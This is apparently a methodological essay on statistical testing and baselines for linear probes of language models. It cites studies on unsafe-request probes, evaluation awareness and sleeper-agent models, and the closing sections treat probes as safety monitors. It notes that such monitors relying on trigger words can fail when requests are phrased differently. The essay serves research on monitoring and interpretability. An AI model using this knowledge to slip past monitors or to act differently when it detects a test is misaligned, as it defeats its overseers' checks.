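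But both probes labelled the same items, and they probably found many of the same ones easy or hard. An unusually easy test set would raise both scores, which hardly affects the difference between them. Only the items on which exactly one probe is right show which probe is better. If A alone is right on $b$ items and B alone on $c$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

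McNemar's test, the usual test for such pairs, calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

The next table shows three cases in which A leads by 20 items. In the third case, the probes disagree about as often as they would if their errors were independent.

| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error (points) | $\chi^2$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.03 |
| 150 | 130 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.23 |
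| 246 | 226 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The same 2-point difference is significant at the 0.05 level in the first case but not in the others. A reader can't tell which case applies from the two accuracies alone, so papers would have to report $b$ and $c$ as well. The test also works for comparing a trained encoder with an untrained one, provided both probes label the same items.

### Tokens and folds that are not independent

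These formulas assume that the items are independent of one another, which is rarely true of tokens from the same sentence. An unusual construction or a mistake by the annotator can affect several of them at once. If every sentence contributes $m$ tokens, and the results for two tokens from the same sentence have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 50 sentences of 20 tokens each and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The standard error in the first case would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 points, and the 2-point difference would no longer be significant. Researchers can avoid the problem by resampling whole sentences instead of single tokens.

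Mehrafarin and Konstas had about 1.77 million hidden states at each layer for LLaMA, but these came from only 9,120 questions, and most tasks had 250 questions. States from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so they split the data by question into five folds and tested each fold with a probe trained on the other four. They report the standard deviation of the AUROC across folds, which had a median of 0.011. For Qwen on a task about judging causes, the AUROC was 0.524 with a standard deviation of 0.053, so there is no good evidence that this probe beat chance.

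The standard deviation across the five folds measures how much the score varies from one fifth of the questions to another. It isn't a confidence interval, and dividing it by $\sqrt{5}$ wouldn't give a reliable standard error, because the five scores aren't independent. Any two training sets share three of their four folds, so if the shared questions happen to produce a good probe, both scores rise.

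*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests whether a probe for unsafe prompts, trained on one language model, still works on models derived from it. The 450 prompts fall into eight groups, and each fold tests the probe on one group after training it on the other seven. The paper calculates 95% intervals from the eight results but calls them "nominal" because any two folds share six of their seven training groups. The true uncertainty is larger, but a single dataset can't show by how much.

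For one model, transferring the probe changed its AUROC by an average of -0.003, with a nominal interval of ±0.042. Because the interval includes a loss of 0.045, the paper claims only that the observed accuracy was similar, and the result doesn't support a stronger claim.

The paper also uses a second test set of 2,474 prompts from other sources. For this test, it trains each probe once, on all 450 original prompts, and estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws 2,474 prompts from the test set with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. This avoids the problem of overlapping folds, but the intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts, not the choice of training prompts.

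### How many test items a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. *On the data requirements of probing* estimates power by simulation. Using probes trained with several seeds, it draws many samples from the test items, applies McNemar's test to each sample and calculates the share of significant results. The table gives the smallest test set with sufficient power for each of four comparisons. These sizes are approximate because each test set was four times as large as the one before it.

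| Comparison | Property | Average gap on the largest test set (points) | Test items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a version damaged by training on scrambled text | Whether two words are swapped | 14.9 | 256 |
| Linear probe and probe with 20 hidden units, on BERT | Sentence length | 2.5 | 3,072 |
| BERT and averaged GloVe vectors | Tense | 3.2 | 4,096 |
| Linear probe and probe with 20 hidden units, on BERT | Whether two words are swapped | 1.3 | More than 16,384 |

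Detecting large gaps between encoders takes only a few hundred items, but detecting gaps of two or three points takes thousands. In the last comparison, the study concludes that the two probes don't differ. That may be right, but failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. The 1.3-point gap is also puzzling. On 16,384 items, the standard error of a difference would be at most about 0.6 points even without pairing, so a steady gap of that size should be easy to detect. The average gap may instead come from a few badly trained probes, which the study mentions as a general problem, or the simulation may have drawn much smaller samples.

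The study also proposes a rule for choosing dataset size after a small pilot experiment. The rule takes a theoretical bound on how far a trained probe can fall short of the best possible one, sets it to half the gap seen in the pilot, and solves for the number of training examples, which grows with the inverse square of the gap. For BERT and GloVe, gaps ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 points across samples of different sizes, so the recommendations ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples. Datasets of that size would have sufficient power, but the rule is of little help in planning because 16,384 examples had been enough in the simulation.

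A calculation based on the paired test is more practical. To detect a difference $d$ with a power of 0.8 at the 0.05 level, the number of items needed is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{D}{d^2},$$

where $D$ is the share of items on which exactly one probe is right. For the invented probes with a 2-point difference, this gives about 1,600, 5,500 or 9,300 items, depending on how often they disagree. Even in the case that was significant, 1,000 items would give a power of only about 0.6. Another researcher with a new test set would have had a good chance of missing the difference.

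### Twenty-five versions of BERT

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained 25 copies of the 12-layer BERT to measure how much results depend on the pretraining seed, which adding test items can't show. The copies differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. Each took about four and a half days to pretrain on 16 specialised chips.

In one experiment, Sellam and colleagues in effect trained a probe, a small classifier that takes vectors from a frozen BERT as input and predicts whether a pronoun refers to a particular phrase. The test set, Winogender, contains 720 sentences that combine 60 occupations with male, female or neutral pronouns. They measured the classifier's accuracy and its gender bias, which they defined as the correlation, across occupations, between its tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the share of women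 in that occupation in the United States. They trained five classifiers on each copy of BERT.

Accuracy was similar for all the copies of BERT, at 62.6 ± 1.2%, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Averaging the correlation over the five classifiers for each copy gave values with a standard deviation of 0.11. The standard deviation would have been about 0.05 if the pretraining seed made no difference, so most of the variation came from differences between the pretrained copies.

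Sellam and colleagues trained 25 further classifiers on each of five copies of BERT. The average correlation was 0.37 for one copy and 0.57 for another. Someone who trained many classifiers on only one of these copies could have measured its bias precisely and still been wrong about BERT models in general.

The spread can be large for fine-tuned models too. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on HANS, a set of examples designed to mislead models that rely on superficial cues. On the misleading examples, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

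To account for both seeds and test items, they propose a method called the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Draw as many pretraining seeds as there are copies, with replacement.
2. Draw a new test set from the original items, also with replacement.
3. Score the drawn copies on the drawn items and average the scores.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

If the researcher trained several probes on each copy, their scores are averaged first. With enough seeds and items, the variance of the average score $\hat\theta$ is approximately

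$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seeds}}}{n_{\text{seeds}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{n_{\text{items}}}.$$

With only one pretrained network, the first term equals the full variance between seeds. A larger test set doesn't reduce this variance, and one network isn't enough to estimate it.

Sellam and colleagues used the method to compare two ways of reducing gender bias. One continues training the existing copies on text with male and female pronouns swapped, and the other trains 25 new copies on such text from the start. The new copies had a lower average correlation, 0.192 compared with 0.256. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. A researcher who ignored the small number of occupations would have reported a clear improvement that the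 data don't support.

Pairing also helps here because each copy with extra training started from one of the original copies, so the method can sample each pair together and compare the two directly. Extra training reduced the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001).

Few research groups could pretrain a large language model 25 times. Mehrafarin and Konstas probed two released models, and *Linear Probes Transfer* probed four base models and the models derived from them. Neither study's measures of spread include variation between pretraining seeds. *Linear Probes Transfer* instead relies on similar results in all four model families, which is some evidence that the results don't depend on one lucky training run. But three of the four base models are from the Qwen2.5 series, so they vary less than four unrelated models would.

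### Reporting the best of many layers

A study that probes every layer and reports the highest accuracy will usually overstate that layer's true accuracy, because a layer can score highest partly by chance. Suppose all layers of a network have the same true accuracy and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of 12 layers would score on average 2.4 points above the true accuracy, and the best of 80 would score 3.6 points above it. In practice the overstatement is smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and the probes share the same test items, so their errors are correlated.

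Significance tests have the same problem. With a threshold of 0.05 and independent tests, the chance that at least one of 12 useless layers passes is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%, and for 80 layers it is 98%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a BERT whose weights are all random. The paper averages the token vectors in each of 300 film-review sentences and tests many features of each layer for a correlation with the reviewer's opinion. Without a correction for the number of tests, some correlations appear significant.

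The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 12 layers, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.004. A comparison with 100 random networks can't produce a p-value that low; that would take at least 239. Comparing the best real score across layers with the best score from each random network or shuffle requires fewer runs and accounts for the similarity between layers.

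A corrected p-value still leaves the reported accuracy too high. Nested selection removes this inflation by keeping the test data out of the choice of layer. *Linear Probes Transfer* applies it as follows:

1. Set aside one of the eight groups of prompts for testing.
2. For every layer, train a simple classifier on six of the other seven groups and score it on the seventh, rotating through all seven.
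3. Choose the layer with the best average score, and train the probe on that layer using all seven groups.
4. Test the probe on the group set aside in step 1, then repeat the whole procedure for the other groups.

The chosen layer varied between folds, from 12 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5-14B. The average score therefore estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, and doesn't show which layer encodes the property best. The paper repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per model and got similar results. This check is slightly weaker because the fixed layer was the median of the layers chosen in the eight folds, so every test group had some influence on the choice.

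A study that probes only a few layers can report results for all of them. Mehrafarin and Konstas probed three late layers in each model and used the middle one for their main results. That layer was within 0.003 AUROC of the best, so their choice can't have inflated the scores by much. They also compared the layers using results paired across the 25 tasks. For LLaMA, the last of the three layers scored slightly higher than the middle one, 0.838 to 0.836 (p = 0.024). This advantage is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three pairs of layers, which lowers the threshold to 0.017. The first layer's disadvantage remains significant (p < 0.000001).

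## Baselines in probing large language models

Since about 2022, many probing studies have shifted from grammar to predicting whether a statement is true, whether a model will answer wrongly or refuse, whether a request is unsafe, or which emotion a text describes. These tasks usually have one label for the whole prompt, and prompts seldom recur, so Hewitt and Liang's control task rarely fits them.

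The main rival explanation for a probe's accuracy is now that the label can be predicted from the prompt's text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* points out that safe and harmful requests use visibly different words in most datasets, so a classifier given only the text does almost as well as a probe. A text-only baseline is a classifier of this kind, trained on the same prompts and labels as the probe but without the network's vectors.

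Text-only baselines seem to be uncommon. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes them as still rare in research on probes for correct answers, but gives no count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists six standards for probing studies, including control tasks, simple probes, and repeated seeds and splits, but not text-only baselines.

### An emotion probe and its baselines

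Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes to recognise ten emotions from the vectors of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each emotion, such as "A tornado came through my area last week" for "terrified". Each probe's input was the average of a description's token vectors at one layer. They chose layer 11 by cross-validation on the training descriptions and tested it once on 800 others, so choosing among 29 layers didn't inflate the score.

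| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Nearest class average at the selected layer | 52.1 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5 |
| Word-count classifier | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The probe scores 53 points above the shuffled-label control and 9 points above the word-count classifier. The 53-point gap supports only the claim that the vectors are associated with the labels. The word-count classifier, which has no access to Llama, scores 44 points above the shuffled-label control.

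The 9-point gap, equal to 72 of the 800 test descriptions, supports the claim that the emotions are easier to read from Llama's contextual layers than from the words alone. Even if the two classifiers' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain the gap.

The layers may have added these 9 points in several ways. They can combine words, so that "not" changes the meaning of "afraid", and they may supply knowledge about how people react to a tornado or a death in the family. They also seem to reduce the number of labeled examples a probe needs. With 80 training examples per emotion, the probe scored 58.7%, higher than the word-count classifier scored with 320.

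The study's four baselines do not include an untrained encoder, such as the randomised Llama that Bao and colleagues used for truth probes. Training a probe on a version of Llama with random layers but trained embeddings would show how much of the 9 points depends on what the layers learned.

The average also hides large differences between emotions. Bollepally and colleagues trained separate probes and word-count classifiers to tell pairs of emotions apart. The last column shows the share of the word-count classifier's errors that the probe eliminates.

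| Pair | Word counts (%) | Probe (%) | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid, terrified | 61.4 | 60.3 | None |
| Angry, furious | 57.2 | 60.9 | 9% |
| Devastated, sad | 66.7 | 75.5 | 26% |
| Lonely, furious | 92.7 | 98.8 | 84% |
| Furious, grateful | 87.5 | 98.0 | 84% |

The probe is much better than word counts at separating very different emotions, but hardly better at separating "angry" from "furious". This may be partly because of the labels, since two people could easily choose different words for the same event. The results support the claim that Llama's vectors distinguish anger from loneliness better than word counts do, but not that they are better at distinguishing all ten emotions from one another.

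The rest of the study uses class averages instead of the trained probe. For each emotion, Bollepally and colleagues subtract the overall average vector from the emotion's average to get a direction. They find that Llama's replies align less with the user's emotion than the user's own messages do, with an average cosine similarity of 0.125 compared with 0.239. But the classifier that used class averages scored 52.1%, slightly below the word-count classifier. The drop in alignment may therefore mean only that the replies contain fewer words like "furious". Applying the word-count classifier to the same messages and replies would test this.

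### Margins over the strongest text baseline

Kazei builds the text-only baseline into the score. His benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 factual questions, some about well-known or obscure facts and others about events after the cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. A model can answer correctly, refuse, or confabulate, which means confidently giving a wrong answer. The probe reads the vector of the last prompt token, before the model has written anything. Its score is

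$$\text{margin} = \text{probe's best accuracy over all layers} - \text{accuracy of the strongest baseline}.$$

Four baselines compete for the last term. One uses word counts, and another uses features such as the question's length and the year it mentions. The other two add the subject area, and then the subject area together with the question's difficulty category. Kazei reports these margins for Qwen3-1.7B:

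| What the probe predicts | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Whether the question is about events after the cutoff | 3.0 |
| Refusal or confabulation | 7.4 |
| Refusal or confabulation, only questions after the cutoff | 9.6 |
| Correct answer or not, all questions | 2.4 |
| Correct answer or not, only questions before the cutoff | 3.0 |
| Correct answer or not, only obscure questions | -2.5 |

The cutoff probe was right 98.2% of the time, 36 points above a baseline that always gives the more common answer. However, nearly all the questions about later events mention a year, and a text-only baseline reached 95.2%, so the probe's accuracy is not good evidence that Qwen represents the limits of its training data.

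The margin for refusals is more convincing. It was about four times the standard deviation across folds, and it remained when Kazei used only questions after the cutoff, where all of Qwen's refusals occurred. The margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the variation between folds. Llama refused 475 of the 487 later questions that it didn't answer correctly. A recent date therefore probably predicts most of its refusals, and a probe can't add much.

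The models rank differently for correct answers. Kazei also tested them on two existing sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, using samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Llama's margins were 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Llama's probe could have been detecting refusals, which counted as incorrect, but the margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed them. Someone who had studied only Qwen on ConfabQA might have concluded that probes for correct answers add almost nothing beyond the text of the question.

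The margin can be biased in either direction. It compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines, so it tends to be slightly positive even when the vectors add nothing. Kazei repeated the procedure with permuted labels and concluded that margins of about one point aren't evidence that the vectors add anything. He also considers his text features a lower bound on what a general text classifier could extract, which would make the margins too large.

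The difficulty category, by contrast, contains the benchmark author's judgement of how well known a fact is, which the question doesn't state. If a model's vectors encode that a question is obscure, they may carry information about the model's own limits, but subtracting this baseline excludes that information from the probe's margin. The margins for correct answers on ConfabQA may therefore understate what the vectors add to the text.

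### Safety probes and prompts with matched words

Researchers can also choose prompts whose words reveal less about the label. XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, uses the same alarming words in both classes. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" *Linear Probes Transfer* uses XSTest to train and test its probes for unsafe requests.

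The paper compares the probes with text-only classifiers based on single words, single words plus word pairs, runs of three to five characters, and prompt length. The character-based classifier did best. The paper then tests the probes and text classifiers on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers, where the task is to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| AUROC | XSTest | OR-Bench |
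|---|---|---|
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

All four probes clearly beat the text classifier on XSTest. On OR-Bench, the Llama probe's lead shrank to 0.03, and its confidence interval overlapped with the text classifier's. A researcher who saw only the XSTest results would have been too confident that these probes detect more than the wording.

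At their default threshold, the probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* concludes from these errors that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful rather than whether it is.

This also reveals a weakness of text-only baselines. The text classifier was trained on only 450 prompts, so a probe may beat it just because the language model's pretraining text contained more alarming words. A stronger baseline would be a classifier that uses another pretrained model's word embeddings, or one trained on many more labelled prompts.

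The paper also cites an earlier, more negative result from *False Sense of Security* (2026), which found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and on phrasing typical of instructions. Simple word-count classifiers performed as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

### Why random directions are a weak comparison

Some studies compare a probe with random directions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined whether six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters distinguish tests from ordinary use. They built a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", by averaging the difference between the two prompts' vectors across the pairs. They then used it to separate WildChat's real user prompts from prompts in MASK, an honesty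 benchmark.

At the best layer, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau interpret this as confirming that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness, but random directions would score near 0.5 for almost any difference between two sets of prompts.

To see why, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two classes' average vectors, $\Sigma$ the covariance within each class, and $d$ the number of dimensions. Along a random direction, the distance between the averages is typically about $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and the standard deviation within each class is about $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d}$. Their ratio is

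$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}}.$$

The denominator adds up the variation in all directions, including thousands unrelated to the property. Suppose the vectors have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means differ by 4 in one of them. A probe that uses this dimension has an AUROC of 0.998. Along a typical random direction, the ratio is $4/64$, and the AUROC is about 0.52 or 0.48, depending on the direction's sign. These numbers would be the same if the dimension that separates the classes represented prompt length.

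Averaging over random directions removes even this small effect, because reversing a direction changes an AUROC of $a$ to $1-a$, and a random direction is just as likely as its reverse. The expected AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5 for any data, even if the classes are easy to separate.

The spread of the random scores can still be useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes probes for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The vectors with and without the trigger were so far apart that many directions separated them. In such a case, random directions should often score far from 0.5, and a researcher who saw this would know not to read much into the meaning of any one direction.

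Random directions are also a useful baseline for statistics that tend to exceed zero by chance. Heidari and colleagues checked whether the probe's score predicted how strongly a model's output showed awareness of being tested. The highest correlation at any layer, ignoring its sign, was 0.188 for Qwen3-32B, but random directions reached 0.134 on the same model. In four of the six models, random directions reached a higher correlation than the probe. Without this comparison, the correlations might have looked like weak evidence of a connection.

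A better control for accuracy would be a direction built in the same way from an unrelated distinction. *Linear Probes Transfer* uses similar controls when measuring how far the direction between safe and unsafe prompts rotates during further training. It builds 38 control directions from other labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. These rotated by comparable amounts, so a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees was not unusual. For evaluation awareness, researchers could build directions from pairs that differ in formality or length and test them on the same WildChat and MASK prompts.

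### Separating evaluation from format

The text explanation is less plausible for the evaluation direction, because Heidari and colleagues built that direction from 16 pairs that don't come from WildChat or MASK, so it can't have been fitted to the vocabulary of those datasets. It might still respond to a general difference between tidy, instruction-like text and casual conversation.

One of their results suggests this. When they averaged the scores over all tokens in Nemotron-49B, the middle layers separated MASK from WildChat with an AUROC of about 0.3, so the orientation that worked for two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, was reversed for MASK. A direction that represented being tested should have the same orientation for all three.

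Standard probes for evaluation awareness compare benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in both purpose and format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies purpose and format independently to separate evaluation awareness from format sensitivity.

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Ordinary-use prompts in benchmark format |
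| Casual format | Opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue dataset | Opening turns from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats |

A probe trained to separate the top-left group from the bottom-right one can succeed by using either purpose or format. Its accuracy on the other two groups would be 100% if it used purpose and 0% if it used format.

The casual evaluation prompts are the weak point of this design. The opening line of a dialogue may not reveal that it comes from a test, so even a model that represents evaluation could miss it. A poor score on these prompts would then reflect a lack of clues in the prompt.

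### Comparing a probe with the model's own output

A researcher can also compare a probe with the model's own outputs or predictions. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to separate ordinary English sentences from copies with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They compared the probe with the same model's average log-probability per token in a sentence.

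The probe did better than log-probability on English benchmarks of human grammaticality judgements, and usually in other languages too. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.70 in Italian, compared with 0.66 and 0.56 for log-probability. But log-probability also depends on how common the words are, which puts it at a disadvantage when the sentences have different words. On minimally different pairs of Dutch sentences, log-probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models tested, although the probe was more accurate on English and Chinese pairs.

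Wang and colleagues also tested the probe on grammatical sentences that differ only in how plausible they are. It did worse than log-probability on these sentences, as expected if it detects grammar rather than likelihood. Such a test is a useful negative control because a probe that succeeded on it would be detecting something other than its intended target.

They decided against asking the models whether a sentence is grammatical as a main baseline, because earlier work had found that such questions can underestimate what a model knows, and small models without instruction training may not be able to answer them. These are good reasons when the aim is to find out what a model knows. Someone who wants to detect ungrammatical sentences would still need to compare the probe with asking the model directly.

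The first word of the answer is an even simpler baseline for Kazei's refusal probe. Almost all of Qwen's refusals start with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten output tokens that best match the probe's direction are all forms of "as". Kazei's steering experiments used a sample of 30 refusals and 30 confabulations. Without steering, all the refusals and 10% of the confabulations started with a typical refusal opening. A rule based only on this opening would have had a balanced accuracy of 95% on the sample, while the probe had 87.4% on the full set of refusals and wrong answers.

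The two figures come from different questions and 60 examples is a small sample, but they suggest that letting Qwen write one word predicts a refusal at least as well as the probe does. The probe still shows that the vector contains more information than the text of the question does. But the vector is only one step away from the model's first word, so this information appears in the output almost immediately.

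A model's output probabilities can also be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Qwen's average probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the others, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. This measure of confidence would therefore be an easy baseline for an error-predicting probe to beat.

Heidari and colleagues looked for spontaneous signs that a model knew it was being tested. All 1,000 prompts came from the MASK benchmark, but at most 6.1% of any model's outputs showed such signs. This number depends heavily on the scoring instructions. A second automated judge with looser instructions found signs in 57% to 67% of outputs from the Olmo models trained beyond the base model, but it mostly counted reasoning about an assigned role that didn't mention a test. Asking a model directly whether a prompt comes from a test would be a fairer baseline for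 the probe than checking whether the model mentions this unprompted.

### Ordinary probes as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

New methods for interpreting a network also need a baseline, and a well-tuned ordinary probe is often the hardest to beat. The clearest example is the sparse autoencoder, which represents each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. The one Kazei used selects 50 of 32,768 features for each vector of 2,048 numbers. If these features correspond to concepts, a probe trained on them might need less data or be less easily misled.

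*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with a group of ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the original vectors, across 113 classification datasets. It focused on four difficult settings, in which labels were scarce, one class was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data.

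Sparse features did better on some individual datasets. But adding them to the methods a selection procedure could choose from didn't consistently improve on the ordinary methods alone. Counting individual wins would have been misleading, because two equally good methods would each win about half of the 113 datasets by chance.

Sparse autoencoders had also looked promising for finding spurious correlations, detecting poor-quality datasets and combining information from several tokens. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods in all three cases. They don't rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

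The choice of ordinary probe as a baseline can determine whether a new method looks like an improvement. In the emotion study, comparing a vector with the class averages gave 52.1% accuracy, while a tuned logistic regression on the same layer of Llama gave 63.6%. A new method with 58% accuracy would look like a clear advance over the class-average probe but would do worse than the logistic regression.

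### Monitoring a model and describing what it represents

How much the text explanation matters depends on what the probe is for. A safety monitor has to flag requests that are likely to be dangerous, but it doesn't have to show what the model represents or explain the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes this point about the sleeper-agent probe, which detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC of over 99%.

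A monitor has to be better than detectors that need less compute. A linear probe needs very little compute when the language model is already running, since it adds one multiplication per input. Alternatives include word-count classifiers, small moderation models and checking the first word of the model's answer. If a probe only matches a word-count classifier, there is little reason to use it.

The comparison also has to use a fixed threshold and the kind of prompts the monitor will receive. In the transfer study, thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. A monitor that has learned particular trigger words may fail when people phrase their requests differently.

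A claim about what a model represents needs different evidence. The researcher has to rule out that the text alone explains the probe's accuracy, by using prompts with matched words, a strong text classifier, or a design that varies the property and the format independently. High accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a claim. Kazei's cutoff probe is right 98.2% of the time and would make a good detector of questions about recent events, but he treats it only as a check that the questions work as intended. The emotion probe is wrong more than a third of the time, but its 9-point lead over word counts is some evidence that Llama's layers add information about emotions.
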